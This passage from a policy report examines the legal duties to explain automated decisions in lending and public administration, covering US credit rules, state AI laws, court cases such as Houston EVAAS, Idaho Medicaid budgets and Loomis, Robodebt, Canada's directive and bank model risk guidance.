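The right-hand side is the same for every set S, so averaging over all orders does not change it. In the example, the Shapley value for late payments is −33 when the reference group is the people who barely passed and −31 when it is all applicants. A lender that moves from a scorecard to a neural network can reasonably say that it has kept its old method and applied it to a new model.

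The old method gave one answer for each reference group, but when inputs interact, more than one answer is possible because each input's effect depends on the others. For the invented applicant with a missed payment, a short credit history and a low income, credit history ranked second under Shapley values, but income ranked second when the problems were added one at a time. The bank therefore has to choose how to average the effects as well as whom to compare her with.

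The way a bank groups a model's inputs can also change which reason ranks first. Suppose a model has three inputs about card debt (the balance, the share of the limit in use and the number of cards near their limit). Each adds 0.03 to an applicant's risk, and a low income adds 0.05. If the bank ranks the inputs separately, income comes first. If it groups the three under "credit card debt", they add 0.09 and income drops to second. A bank could sometimes get the reason it prefers to give just by changing how it groups the inputs.

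Regulation B does not settle how a lender should identify the principal reasons for a refusal when its model is opaque. A bank can easily meet the requirement to name factors that the model actually scored, since most inputs will have had some effect, but identifying the principal reasons is harder. The CFPB's comment explains how to do this only for systems that score each factor separately, which an opaque model does not do. In practice, the lender's choice of method determines which reasons count as principal.

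### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB addressed opaque models directly in two circulars, which are policy statements to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, it said that lenders may not make credit decisions with algorithms so complex that the lenders can't identify the reasons for those decisions. A lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence. In a note, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

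This came close to a ban on some opaque models, though the circular did not specify what would count as validation. A lender could show that it had calculated its Shapley values correctly against a stated reference group, but not that they were the only correct measure of what mattered most.

Regulation B's sample forms for the letter include a checklist of common reasons, but the CFPB warned in Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, that ticking the nearest one is not enough. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" probably won't do, even if the lender sees profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would likely have to name the type of shop or goods. In a real case from 2008, the Federal Trade Commission alleged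 that CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents that the Bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Bureau explained that it would keep guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong enough interest in relying on the old documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The notice covers dozens of documents and contains no argument that either circular had misread the law.

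The circulars imposed no requirements of their own. Their main points rested on the statute, Regulation B and the official comments, all of which still require specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated technology. A lender that can't work out its reasons therefore still breaks the law when it refuses someone credit.

Borrowers lost the Bureau's public commitment to that reading, along with the note on validation and the worked examples. This loss matters most in borderline cases, such as whether "purchasing history" is specific enough. The Bureau has also promised not to prioritise enforcement against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can still act, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in consumers' lawsuits. Judges don't have to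 follow the documents, but could find their reasoning persuasive.

### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

Suppose a bank's model gives low scores to people who have recently changed jobs, and as a result the bank unintentionally refuses far more women than men. Under the *effects test*, also called *disparate impact*, the practice could still have been unlawful if the bank had no adequate justification for it. Regulation B recognised such claims from 1977 until this year.

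The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed the effects test from the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for the test. A neutral criterion is a problem only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis.

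The Bureau argues mainly from the wording of the statute. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover unintended effects when their text refers to the consequences of actions, and the Bureau finds no such language in ECOA. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. Regulators relied on that report for almost fifty years. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal came from individuals, and most commenters opposed it. Many argued that the effects test was especially important for decisions driven by artificial intelligence.

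The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA. Fair-housing groups and others sued in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. Both sides are due to finish filing written arguments on 12 January 2027. The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the Bureau. A win for the plaintiffs would not by itself change the Bureau's priorities. The Bureau had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

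The duty to give reasons, in section 1002.9 of Regulation B, did not change. The CFPB amended sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15, along with some of the official comments, and states that the rule creates no new or revised disclosure requirements.

### What a letter can prove on its own

Individual refusal letters may matter more now that the effects test is gone from the regulation. A borrower who suspects discrimination now needs evidence of intent, and the letter may be the only document they have. A specific letter can sometimes provide a lead. Someone who learns that a lender cut their limit because of the shops they use can ask who chose those shops and why. If someone chose them to screen out an ethnic group, the lender has still broken the law.

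But a letter describes one applicant, and discrimination is often visible only when groups are compared. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the bank with the rule about job changes, and it refuses 150 of the men and 300 of the women. Each of the 450 letters accurately lists "time in current job". A refused woman cannot learn from her letter that the bank refuses women twice as often as men. Even if all 450 people pooled their letters, they would still need to know how many men and women the bank had approved.

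Before July, the group figures showed that a practice hit one group harder, and the letters helped to identify the factor responsible. Under the new regulation, the same evidence is not enough without proof of intention. The change matters especially for opaque models, because training can combine innocent-looking inputs into a close substitute for sex or ethnicity without anyone planning it. Although knowing about an effect is different from intending it, a lender who discovers such a substitute and keeps the model might find it harder to deny intention.

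The change also weakens the letter as a deterrent. Lenders now have less reason to fear naming a neutral factor with a lopsided effect, which previously might have led a lawyer to ask for the figures. Letters matter more only in the sense that borrowers have lost the alternative, and letters are a poor replacement for it. They remain just as useful for correcting errors, since someone who learns that a late payment counted against them can still prove that they paid on time.

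The loss is also only partial, because the Supreme Court has accepted effects claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under the main federal law on discrimination at work. The rule mostly affects other credit, such as credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

### Colorado and California

No general federal law requires such a letter when someone loses a job or a flat because of a model that doesn't use a credit report. Two states will partly fill this gap on 1 January 2027.

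Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The old act would have required deployers to assess the impact of high-risk systems and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the new act, SB 26-189, drops both duties and relies on disclosure instead. The new act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, credit, insurance, health care and government services in which an automated system "materially influences" the result.

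Deployers will have to give notice that they use such a system. After an adverse outcome, they will have 30 days to send a plain-language account, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). According to Brightmine's summary, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, the account must describe the decision and the system's role in it. It must also tell people how to ask for more information about the system and its data, correct inaccurate data, and request meaningful human review. These requirements are closer to Article 86 of the EU's AI Act than to ECOA. Describing a decision does not necessarily mean listing the principal reasons for it, so a deployer might comply with a fairly general letter. However, ECOA does not give people a right to human review.

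Enforcement is weak. According to EPIC, a privacy group, only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, individuals cannot sue under it, and many of the industries likely to use these systems are exempt. Until 2030, firms will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before they face a penalty. The attorney general's detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least another year because the attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the start date could also move if a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI succeeds.

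California's privacy regulator has issued rules that start on the same day, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. They give people a right to ask a business how it used an automated system to make a significant decision about them. The business must explain in plain language why it used the system, enough of the system's logic for the person to understand how it turned their data into an output, and how it used that output in the decision. This is closer to the GDPR's right, which also requires the person to ask, than to a list of reasons. The business can withhold trade secrets.

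California and Colorado differ most in how much human involvement exempts a decision from their rules. California's rules apply only when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, while in Colorado it is enough for the system to influence the decision. In the earlier example, an employer's system ranks 400 CVs and a recruiter carefully reads the top 40. The applicant ranked 300th, whose CV nobody read, could probably ask for an explanation in either state. The applicant ranked 30th would probably have a right to one only in Colorado.

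California's rules treat lending as a significant decision, but they will change less for borrowers than this suggests. The underlying privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of what a bank holds on its customers. A Californian whose bank refuses a loan will usually still get only the short list of reasons that ECOA requires.

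## Reasons owed by public authorities

A borrower refused by one bank can apply to another, but a disabled person whose state cuts their care budget has no other programme to try, and a defendant cannot choose a different sentencing court. Public authorities can also take things from people by force of law. In the Dutch childcare benefits cases, tax officials used a model to flag families and told those families to repay their benefits. According to Prajescu and Confalonieri, the model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality.

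Public authorities also owe reasons because their officials may act only within powers that the law grants, whereas a bank may refuse a loan for almost any reason that the law does not forbid. A court can't tell whether an official's decision fell within those powers unless someone can state the grounds for it.

Legal systems differ in how they require public authorities to give reasons. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the Union's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. English common law has no general duty to give reasons, though statutes and judges impose one in many situations. In the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment bars states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and several leading cases on algorithms in government depend on that clause.

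### The argument from due process

The argument that unexplained automated decisions are unconstitutional has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The state may not take away someone's liberty or property without a fair procedure. Property includes a benefit the person already receives, or a job that the employer can end only for good cause.
2. A procedure is fair only if the person has a real chance to answer the case against them.
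3. Nobody can answer a case without knowing its grounds in enough detail to find a mistake.
4. Some automated decisions come without that detail, because the model behind them is opaque.
5. Those decisions therefore breach due process, even when the result happens to be correct.

The first premise does not hold for everyone. A federal court in Tennessee held that teachers who missed a bonus because of an algorithm had no property right in the bonus. Someone whom a system merely selects for investigation may have the same problem.

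Most of the dispute is over the third premise, because "enough detail" is a matter of degree. American courts settle it with the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of error together with the value of any extra safeguard, and the government's interest, including cost. Governments usually reply that explaining every case is expensive and slows down the service, or they defend secrecy on the two familiar grounds of protecting trade secrets and preventing gaming. They often add that the score was only one factor in a human decision, which disputes the fourth premise.

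### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the statewide average. The district based its ratings on the gap divided by its statistical uncertainty, and a score below −2 put the teacher in the lowest band. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

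SAS kept its equations and code secret from the teachers and, as Education Week (2017) reported, from the district. The district did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access than any teacher would get. The district also refused to recalculate just one teacher's score after finding a mistake, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of all teachers, which might change other teachers' results.

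The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court overturned those dismissals in 1982 because the urine samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested. The judge thought general guides to EVAAS were inadequate for the teachers, just as a description of the laboratory's general methods had been for the controllers. A list of the main factors, like the one an American lender sends, would probably have been inadequate too, because nobody could use it to check the calculation.

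The judge accepted that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business. The remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This seems a good answer to the trade-secret argument, because a supplier's right to keep a formula secret does not include a right to have the government use it. The judge also rejected the claim that EVAAS was only one factor, because a hearing officer could not freely disregard the score the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

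The ruling was narrower than some accounts suggest. It let the procedural claim go to trial without deciding it. The judge also took "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had applied its own formula correctly to the right data. The teachers separately challenged whether the formula measured good teaching, and they lost because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as they are rational. If SAS had published everything, Houston might have been free to keep dismissing teachers based on a formula whose value researchers still disputed.

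The parties settled in October 2017. According to the union's press release, reposted by Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The AFT, the national union, adds that the district had to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already dropped EVAAS in 2016, so the settlement mainly restricts what it can use next.

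### Idaho's care budgets

*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned a simple spreadsheet that Idaho's Medicaid programme used to set annual care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. For one woman, the formula started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments for a list of needs. Anyone who could read a points scorecard could have followed it. But the state called the formula a trade secret when it cut people's budgets in 2011, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represented the people affected.

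The letters were no more helpful. The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* quotes the judge as writing that the notice offered "nothing more than the general explanation that several factors may have affected" a budget. The notice did not identify the factors that had lowered the recipient's budget.

Litigation made the tool's history public. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state started with 3,512 records but built the formula from 733, after dropping the rest because of errors, unmatched identity numbers and missing data. One entry gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The state's staff estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 percent of people, but the state had never checked the actual number.

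The state replied that the average participant spent less than their budget, but hundreds of people still had budgets that were too small. Before the state ended human reconsideration of budgets, 62 percent of reconsidered budgets went up. People with bad budgets were presumably more likely to ask for reconsideration, so this does not mean that most budgets were wrong, but it suggests that the errors were easy to find when someone checked.

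The state also banned the assessment booklet from appeal hearings. Assessors used this copyrighted booklet of about 20 pages to score each person, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets, where a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The publisher feared lost sales and people "teaching to the test". Applying the *Mathews* test, the judge found that the risk of error outweighed both concerns, which the state could largely address by showing people only the scoring pages under a confidentiality order. He also thought written standards for appeals would recover some of their cost by making hearings quicker.

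He went further than the Houston court would a year later, holding that the tool was so unreliable that using it deprived people of their property arbitrarily, regardless of what the letters contained. The two rulings are hard to compare directly because the Houston teachers had framed their complaint about quality as a claim that the system was irrational, which is very difficult to prove. The Idaho plaintiffs also had the state's own evidence about its data. They could hardly have argued that the tool was unreliable without seeing how the state had built it, which is perhaps the best practical argument for disclosure.

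Idaho then agreed to introduce a new tool, with a target of 2019, and chose an assessment called the SIS-A. Its publisher would not let Medicaid recipients see the user's manual. The state asked for permission to withhold it, arguing that wide release could invalidate the tool and end the contract, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that hiding the manual throughout the process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as the ACLU of Idaho reported. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

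The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) held the state in contempt on 31 March 2025, nearly three years after a court-ordered deadline, for delaying the launch without permission. The contempt finding was not about the choice of a secret tool. A working group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers had evaluated the SIS-A, apparently without asking whether the people it assessed could read the manual. The judge remarked that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". Idaho was still selecting a replacement in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

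Throughout this time, people could keep the budgets they had before the cuts if those were higher. The lawsuit therefore did much more to protect their money than to produce a system that anyone could explain to them.

### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The court sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five under supervision. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, would not disclose how the tool weighed the factors behind its scores. An expert witness pointed out that the sentencing court did not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

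In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court voted 7–0 to allow COMPAS at sentencing, with restrictions (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016). The court noted that the defendant, Loomis, could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, which were mostly about his criminal record. He could also argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. The sentencing court had said it would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

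The first part of this reasoning is weak, because a score can be wrong even when the answers behind it are correct. A loan applicant who knows that the bank has recorded one late payment, but not whether it lowered the score by 5 points or 45, cannot tell whether the bank added up the total correctly, let alone whether the weight is reasonable. Loomis was in the same position, which the Houston court later found unacceptable for teachers.

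The Wisconsin court relied on limits and warnings instead. Judges may not treat the score as the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community. Officials must also attach disclaimers about the tool's secrecy and the lack of validation in Wisconsin, according to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*. A judge who learns that the score has not been validated on local people has a reason to distrust it but cannot work out how much to discount it.

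In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the sentence stood and Wisconsin's courts could keep using COMPAS. The Houston opinion cites *Loomis* as a case about a "non-determinative factor", and in principle the two rulings are consistent, with the state owing more disclosure the more a score influences the decision. But it is hard to prove how much influence a score had. The Houston teachers had policies and removal targets that contradicted the district's account of its practice, while a defendant usually has only the judge's statement that the score made no difference.

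### Fraud detection and airline passengers

The argument that disclosure would help people game the system is more persuasive in fraud detection, where the people being checked may be trying to avoid detection. SyRI was a Dutch system that linked data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government withheld SyRI's risk model and indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew them.

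In 2020, the Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, for violating the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The court accepted that fraud detection met a pressing social need but found no fair balance between that aim and the intrusion, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. The University of Antwerp's summary adds that the law gave people too little insight into the indicators and how the model worked. Because the court reviewed the legislation as a whole, nobody had to prove that SyRI had wronged them personally, which is an advantage when people may not know that a system has flagged them.

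According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal and the judgment is final. Several cities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019. The ruling left room for a new law with better safeguards, so it did not decide how much a fraud-detection agency may keep secret.

In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice came closer to answering that in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19). A Belgian human rights group had challenged the rules under which governments screen airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The screening checks passengers against databases and against criteria that officials set in advance. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected the match for at least five of every six people the automated check had identified.

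The court held that criteria set in advance cannot come from a self-learning system that changes them, or their weights, without human review. It reasoned that such a system might make it impossible to find out why the program had picked a particular passenger. The passenger could then lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, especially when challenging the match as discriminatory.

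The court also ruled that officials may keep the exact criteria secret before a lawsuit, but they must let the person understand how the criteria and the program work, so that the person can decide whether to sue. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The person must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk. This compromise is also sensible for fraud detection, because a smuggler or fraudster learns little from a general description, and the detailed criteria come out only in a lawsuit.

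The judgment's reach is uncertain. The court derived the ban on self-learning systems from the words "pre-determined criteria" in one directive, so the ban does not automatically apply to a tax office. The argument about Article 47 is more general, and a lawyer could raise it wherever an authority applies EU law with a model that its own staff cannot understand.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that decisions can be unaccountable even without an opaque model, because its central calculation was simple division. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to claim that people on benefits had been overpaid. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

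Suppose a man works for ten fortnights at $2,600 each, loses his job, and claims benefits for the remaining sixteen fortnights of the year. He correctly reports no income in those sixteen. The scheme spreads his annual income of $26,000 evenly across the year, which puts his earnings at $1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (invented figures), he was entitled to the full $500, but the formula allows him only $50. The scheme therefore bills him for the $450 difference in each of the sixteen fortnights, a total of $7,200, although he owes nothing.

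The government asserted about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people in this way, according to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a class-action settlement. The government had conceded in a November 2019 test case that an averaged income alone could not lawfully establish a debt.

Letters that explained how officials had calculated the debt would have helped, because many recipients did not learn this and had to disprove the debt with payslips that were sometimes years old. Some people did work out the calculation, and they appealed and won. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging could not support the debts. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department that ran the scheme neither appealed against them nor applied them to anybody else. Policy officials in the social services department had received legal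 advice in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation.

The failure was mostly one of legality and authority. It was easy to tell an affected person what caused an output, but nobody had a good answer for why the rule was acceptable, and the people who could have stopped the scheme did not. An interpretable model makes an unlawful rule easier to spot, but someone must still have a duty to act on what people find.

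The Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme recommended in 2023 that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine their business rules. Some reforms have followed, including a new Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024. It has a panel for cases that raise wider issues and a duty to publish significant decisions, which addresses the lack of publicity around the early Robodebt rulings. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. This general notice does not entitle anyone to an explanation of their own case. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

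The same kind of error has already recurred. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that an automated system had cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had changed the law so that officials had to consider each person's circumstances first, but nobody had changed the system to match.

### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal departments and covers simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces a score and assigns one of four levels. In the Directive's original form, the duties to explain were these:

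| Level | Likely effects | Explanation owed | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little impact, reversible and brief | A general account of common results, for example on a website | May be automatic |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | An individual explanation of a refusal, on request | May be automatic |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | An individual explanation with every refusal | A person |
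| IV | Very high, irreversible and permanent | An individual explanation with every refusal | A person |

A 2023 revision requires an individual explanation to include both a technical account and a justification of the decision. The technical account covers the system's role, the data and criteria it used, and its output and how to interpret it. The justification must include the principal factors behind the decision. This is more than an American lender has to provide.

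Scaling the duty to explain answers the efficiency reply fairly well, because departments explain the most where mistakes do the most harm. The main weakness is that each department scores its own system. A department that expects its errors to be easy to reverse will give its system a lower level, and Robodebt's designers might well have argued that a debt notice is reversible because people can dispute it. If Robodebt had been rated Level III, every letter would have had to explain the averaging, and more people would have challenged their debts, though the Directive could not have made the department accept that it was wrong.

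The United States has been less specific than Canada. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to offer people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, but its memorandum contains no graded duty to explain like Canada's.

### Checking the reasons against the statute

Robodebt's rule did not match the legislation behind it, and a computer might catch such mismatches. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a program that checks whether the reason in a benefit notice legally supports the decision. They tried it on CalFresh, California's version of the federal food-assistance programme. They point out that an applicant needs lawful reasons whether a neural network or ordinary rules produced the decision.

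The program works in four steps:

1. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each eligibility regulation into a logical rule and keeps a citation to its source.
2. The same model translates the reason in the notice into logic, using the same vocabulary.
3. The program adds the facts of the case, such as income and household size.
4. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, it names the regulations involved.

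In one example, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41, against a limit of $2,082. The solver found the notice consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction and cited the right regulation.

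They repeated this with 50 cases from California's public register of appeal decisions, ten on each of five topics. The program correctly classified about 98 percent of the original and reversed versions. It was worse at identifying the relevant regulations. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unnecessary citations, it scored 0.83 for citizenship cases but only 0.51 for income cases.

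These results are more modest than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the method reveals violations even in explanations that look reasonable, but the researchers created every violation in the test by reversing a decision. For example, a notice that grants benefits because the applicant earns too much would not look reasonable. The study found no unlawful notice that an agency had actually sent, and each test case depended on a single regulation, whereas real cases often involve several. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that they tested controlled cases and that some legal standards are too open-ended to encode.

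The San Diego man's case also shows what a legally sound reason can leave out. He did not dispute his earnings, but he told the hearing that someone had assured him his unemployment benefit would not count as income. The reason quoted from the notice does not mention unemployment benefit. The program passed the reason because it was lawful, but he still had to go to a hearing to discuss the one point he thought the county had wrong.

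A version of this check might have flagged Robodebt if someone had correctly encoded the rule that entitlement depends on each fortnight's income and had entered the averaged figure as an average. An agency that entered the average as the person's actual fortnightly income would have passed the check.

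## What supervisors require of banks and other regulated firms

The program that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built checks one benefit notice at a time. Bank supervisors usually ask whether a model is fit to decide thousands of cases, so they want an explanation of the model rather than of the decision about any particular applicant. The bank has to show that it knows where the model is weak, that someone independent has looked for faults in it, and that staff will notice if it gets worse.

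American supervisors set out these expectations in guidance on *model risk management*. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the first full version in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three core parts of model validation listed in OCC (2011), which are conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

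### One credit model under review

Suppose a bank wants to replace its points scorecard with an ensemble of 500 decision trees that predicts the risk of default on personal loans. The bank would refuse any applicant whose predicted risk is 0.20 or above. The figures that follow are invented.

Before building a model, the developer documents its purpose. The developer then records where the data came from, which predictors were tried and dropped, and what the model can't do. For example, the file might warn that the training data contains hardly any self-employed people. That warning matters if a sales manager later wants to offer the loan to shopkeepers, because under SR 26-2, a bank that extends a model beyond its original use should consider further analysis first.

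A validator who did not build the model then examines its conceptual soundness, or whether its design and assumptions make sense. The validator could question every row of the scorecard, but not every one of 32,000 leaves. The agencies accept this in SR 26-2, writing that assessing a model's theoretical construction may be important in some cases, while in others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

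An interpretability measure could be a set of SHAP values, which the validator can check by rerunning the model. It could also be a simpler test. For example, the validator might add one late payment to every application and score them all again. If the predicted risk falls for 6 percent of applicants, the model's trees have probably learned a chance pattern in the data, and the developer has to find it.

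To benchmark the ensemble, the validator runs it and the old scorecard on the same 10,000 past loans and selects the 8,000 that each model rates best. If 480 of the ensemble's selections defaulted and 492 of the scorecard's did, the bank may decide that avoiding twelve defaults does not justify giving up a model its staff can read. The comparison also identifies the applicants on whom the models disagree, so the validator can read their files, but it does not explain why the models differ.

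Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. A year after launch, the bank's results on 10,000 new loans might look like this:

| Predicted risk | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 5% | 4,000 | 120 | 124 |
| 5 to 10% | 3,000 | 210 | 222 |
| 10 to 15% | 2,000 | 240 | 251 |
| 15 to 20% | 1,000 | 170 | 263 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **740** | **860** |

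Most of the excess is in the last band, where chance alone would rarely shift the figure by more than about 25. The model underestimates the risk of people just below the cut-off. The bank could recalibrate the model and lower the cut-off to 0.15 in the meantime.

The table leaves out everyone the bank refused, because they never had a loan to repay. For example, if the model overestimates the risk of lending to recent immigrants with short credit histories, the bank loses some good customers, but its outcomes analysis doesn't show the error. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of people it would otherwise refuse, though this would lead to some extra defaults. SR 26-2 does not mention this.

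Monitoring can't always wait for repayments, so banks also watch whether the applicants themselves are changing. One common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of applicants in risk band i when the bank built the model, and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose the shares in four bands, from safest to riskiest, were 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and are now 25, 28, 24 and 23 percent. The index is 0.19. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 is stable and a value above 0.25 calls for action, so 0.19 warrants investigation. If the bank refuses the applicants in the riskiest band, its refusal rate has more than doubled. The index does not identify the cause, which might be a recession, an advertising campaign or a broken data feed.

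All of this depends on people with the authority to act on what they find, a principle the American guidance calls *effective challenge*. In 2011 the Federal Reserve wrote that it depended on incentives, competence and influence, and the 2026 version, SR 26-2, lists much the same conditions. A validator has the wrong incentives if their manager earns a bonus on loan volume, and has no influence if nobody has to answer their reports. SR 26-2 also describes naming the individuals responsible for development, validation and monitoring as sound governance, and for the tree ensemble the most important person to name is probably the one who can switch it off.

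### What changed in April 2026

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that use statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce estimates | Only complex ones; simple arithmetic and fixed rules without such theory do not count |
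| Model risk | Adverse consequences of decisions based on wrong or misused outputs | Adverse financial consequences |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose and method warrant |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |
| Departing from the guidance | No explicit disclaimer | No supervisory criticism for this alone |

CRA (2026), a consultancy that helps banks with this work, describes the old framework as comparatively prescriptive. There is a reasonable case for loosening it, because a large bank may have hundreds of models, and reviewing a forecast of branch visits leaves a validator less time to review a model used to decide loan applications. Under SR 26-2, a bank can limit its work on models it considers immaterial to little more than listing and monitoring them, and concentrate on the rest.

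The disclaimer is harder to defend. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote adds that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit model therefore can't criticize the omission alone and has to argue that it is unsafe, which is difficult before the model has caused any losses. Guidance never had the force of law, but a bank that skipped validation had more reason to expect criticism under SR 11-7.

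The new definition of a model also excludes some calculations that can do a lot of harm. Robodebt's division by 26 would not have counted as a model, because it was simple arithmetic. A points scorecard presumably still counts, since it rests on statistics, although a bank could argue that it is not "complex". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also withdrew a 1997 document for examiners on credit scoring models, including an appendix on safety, soundness and compliance.

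### Generative AI and the promised request for information

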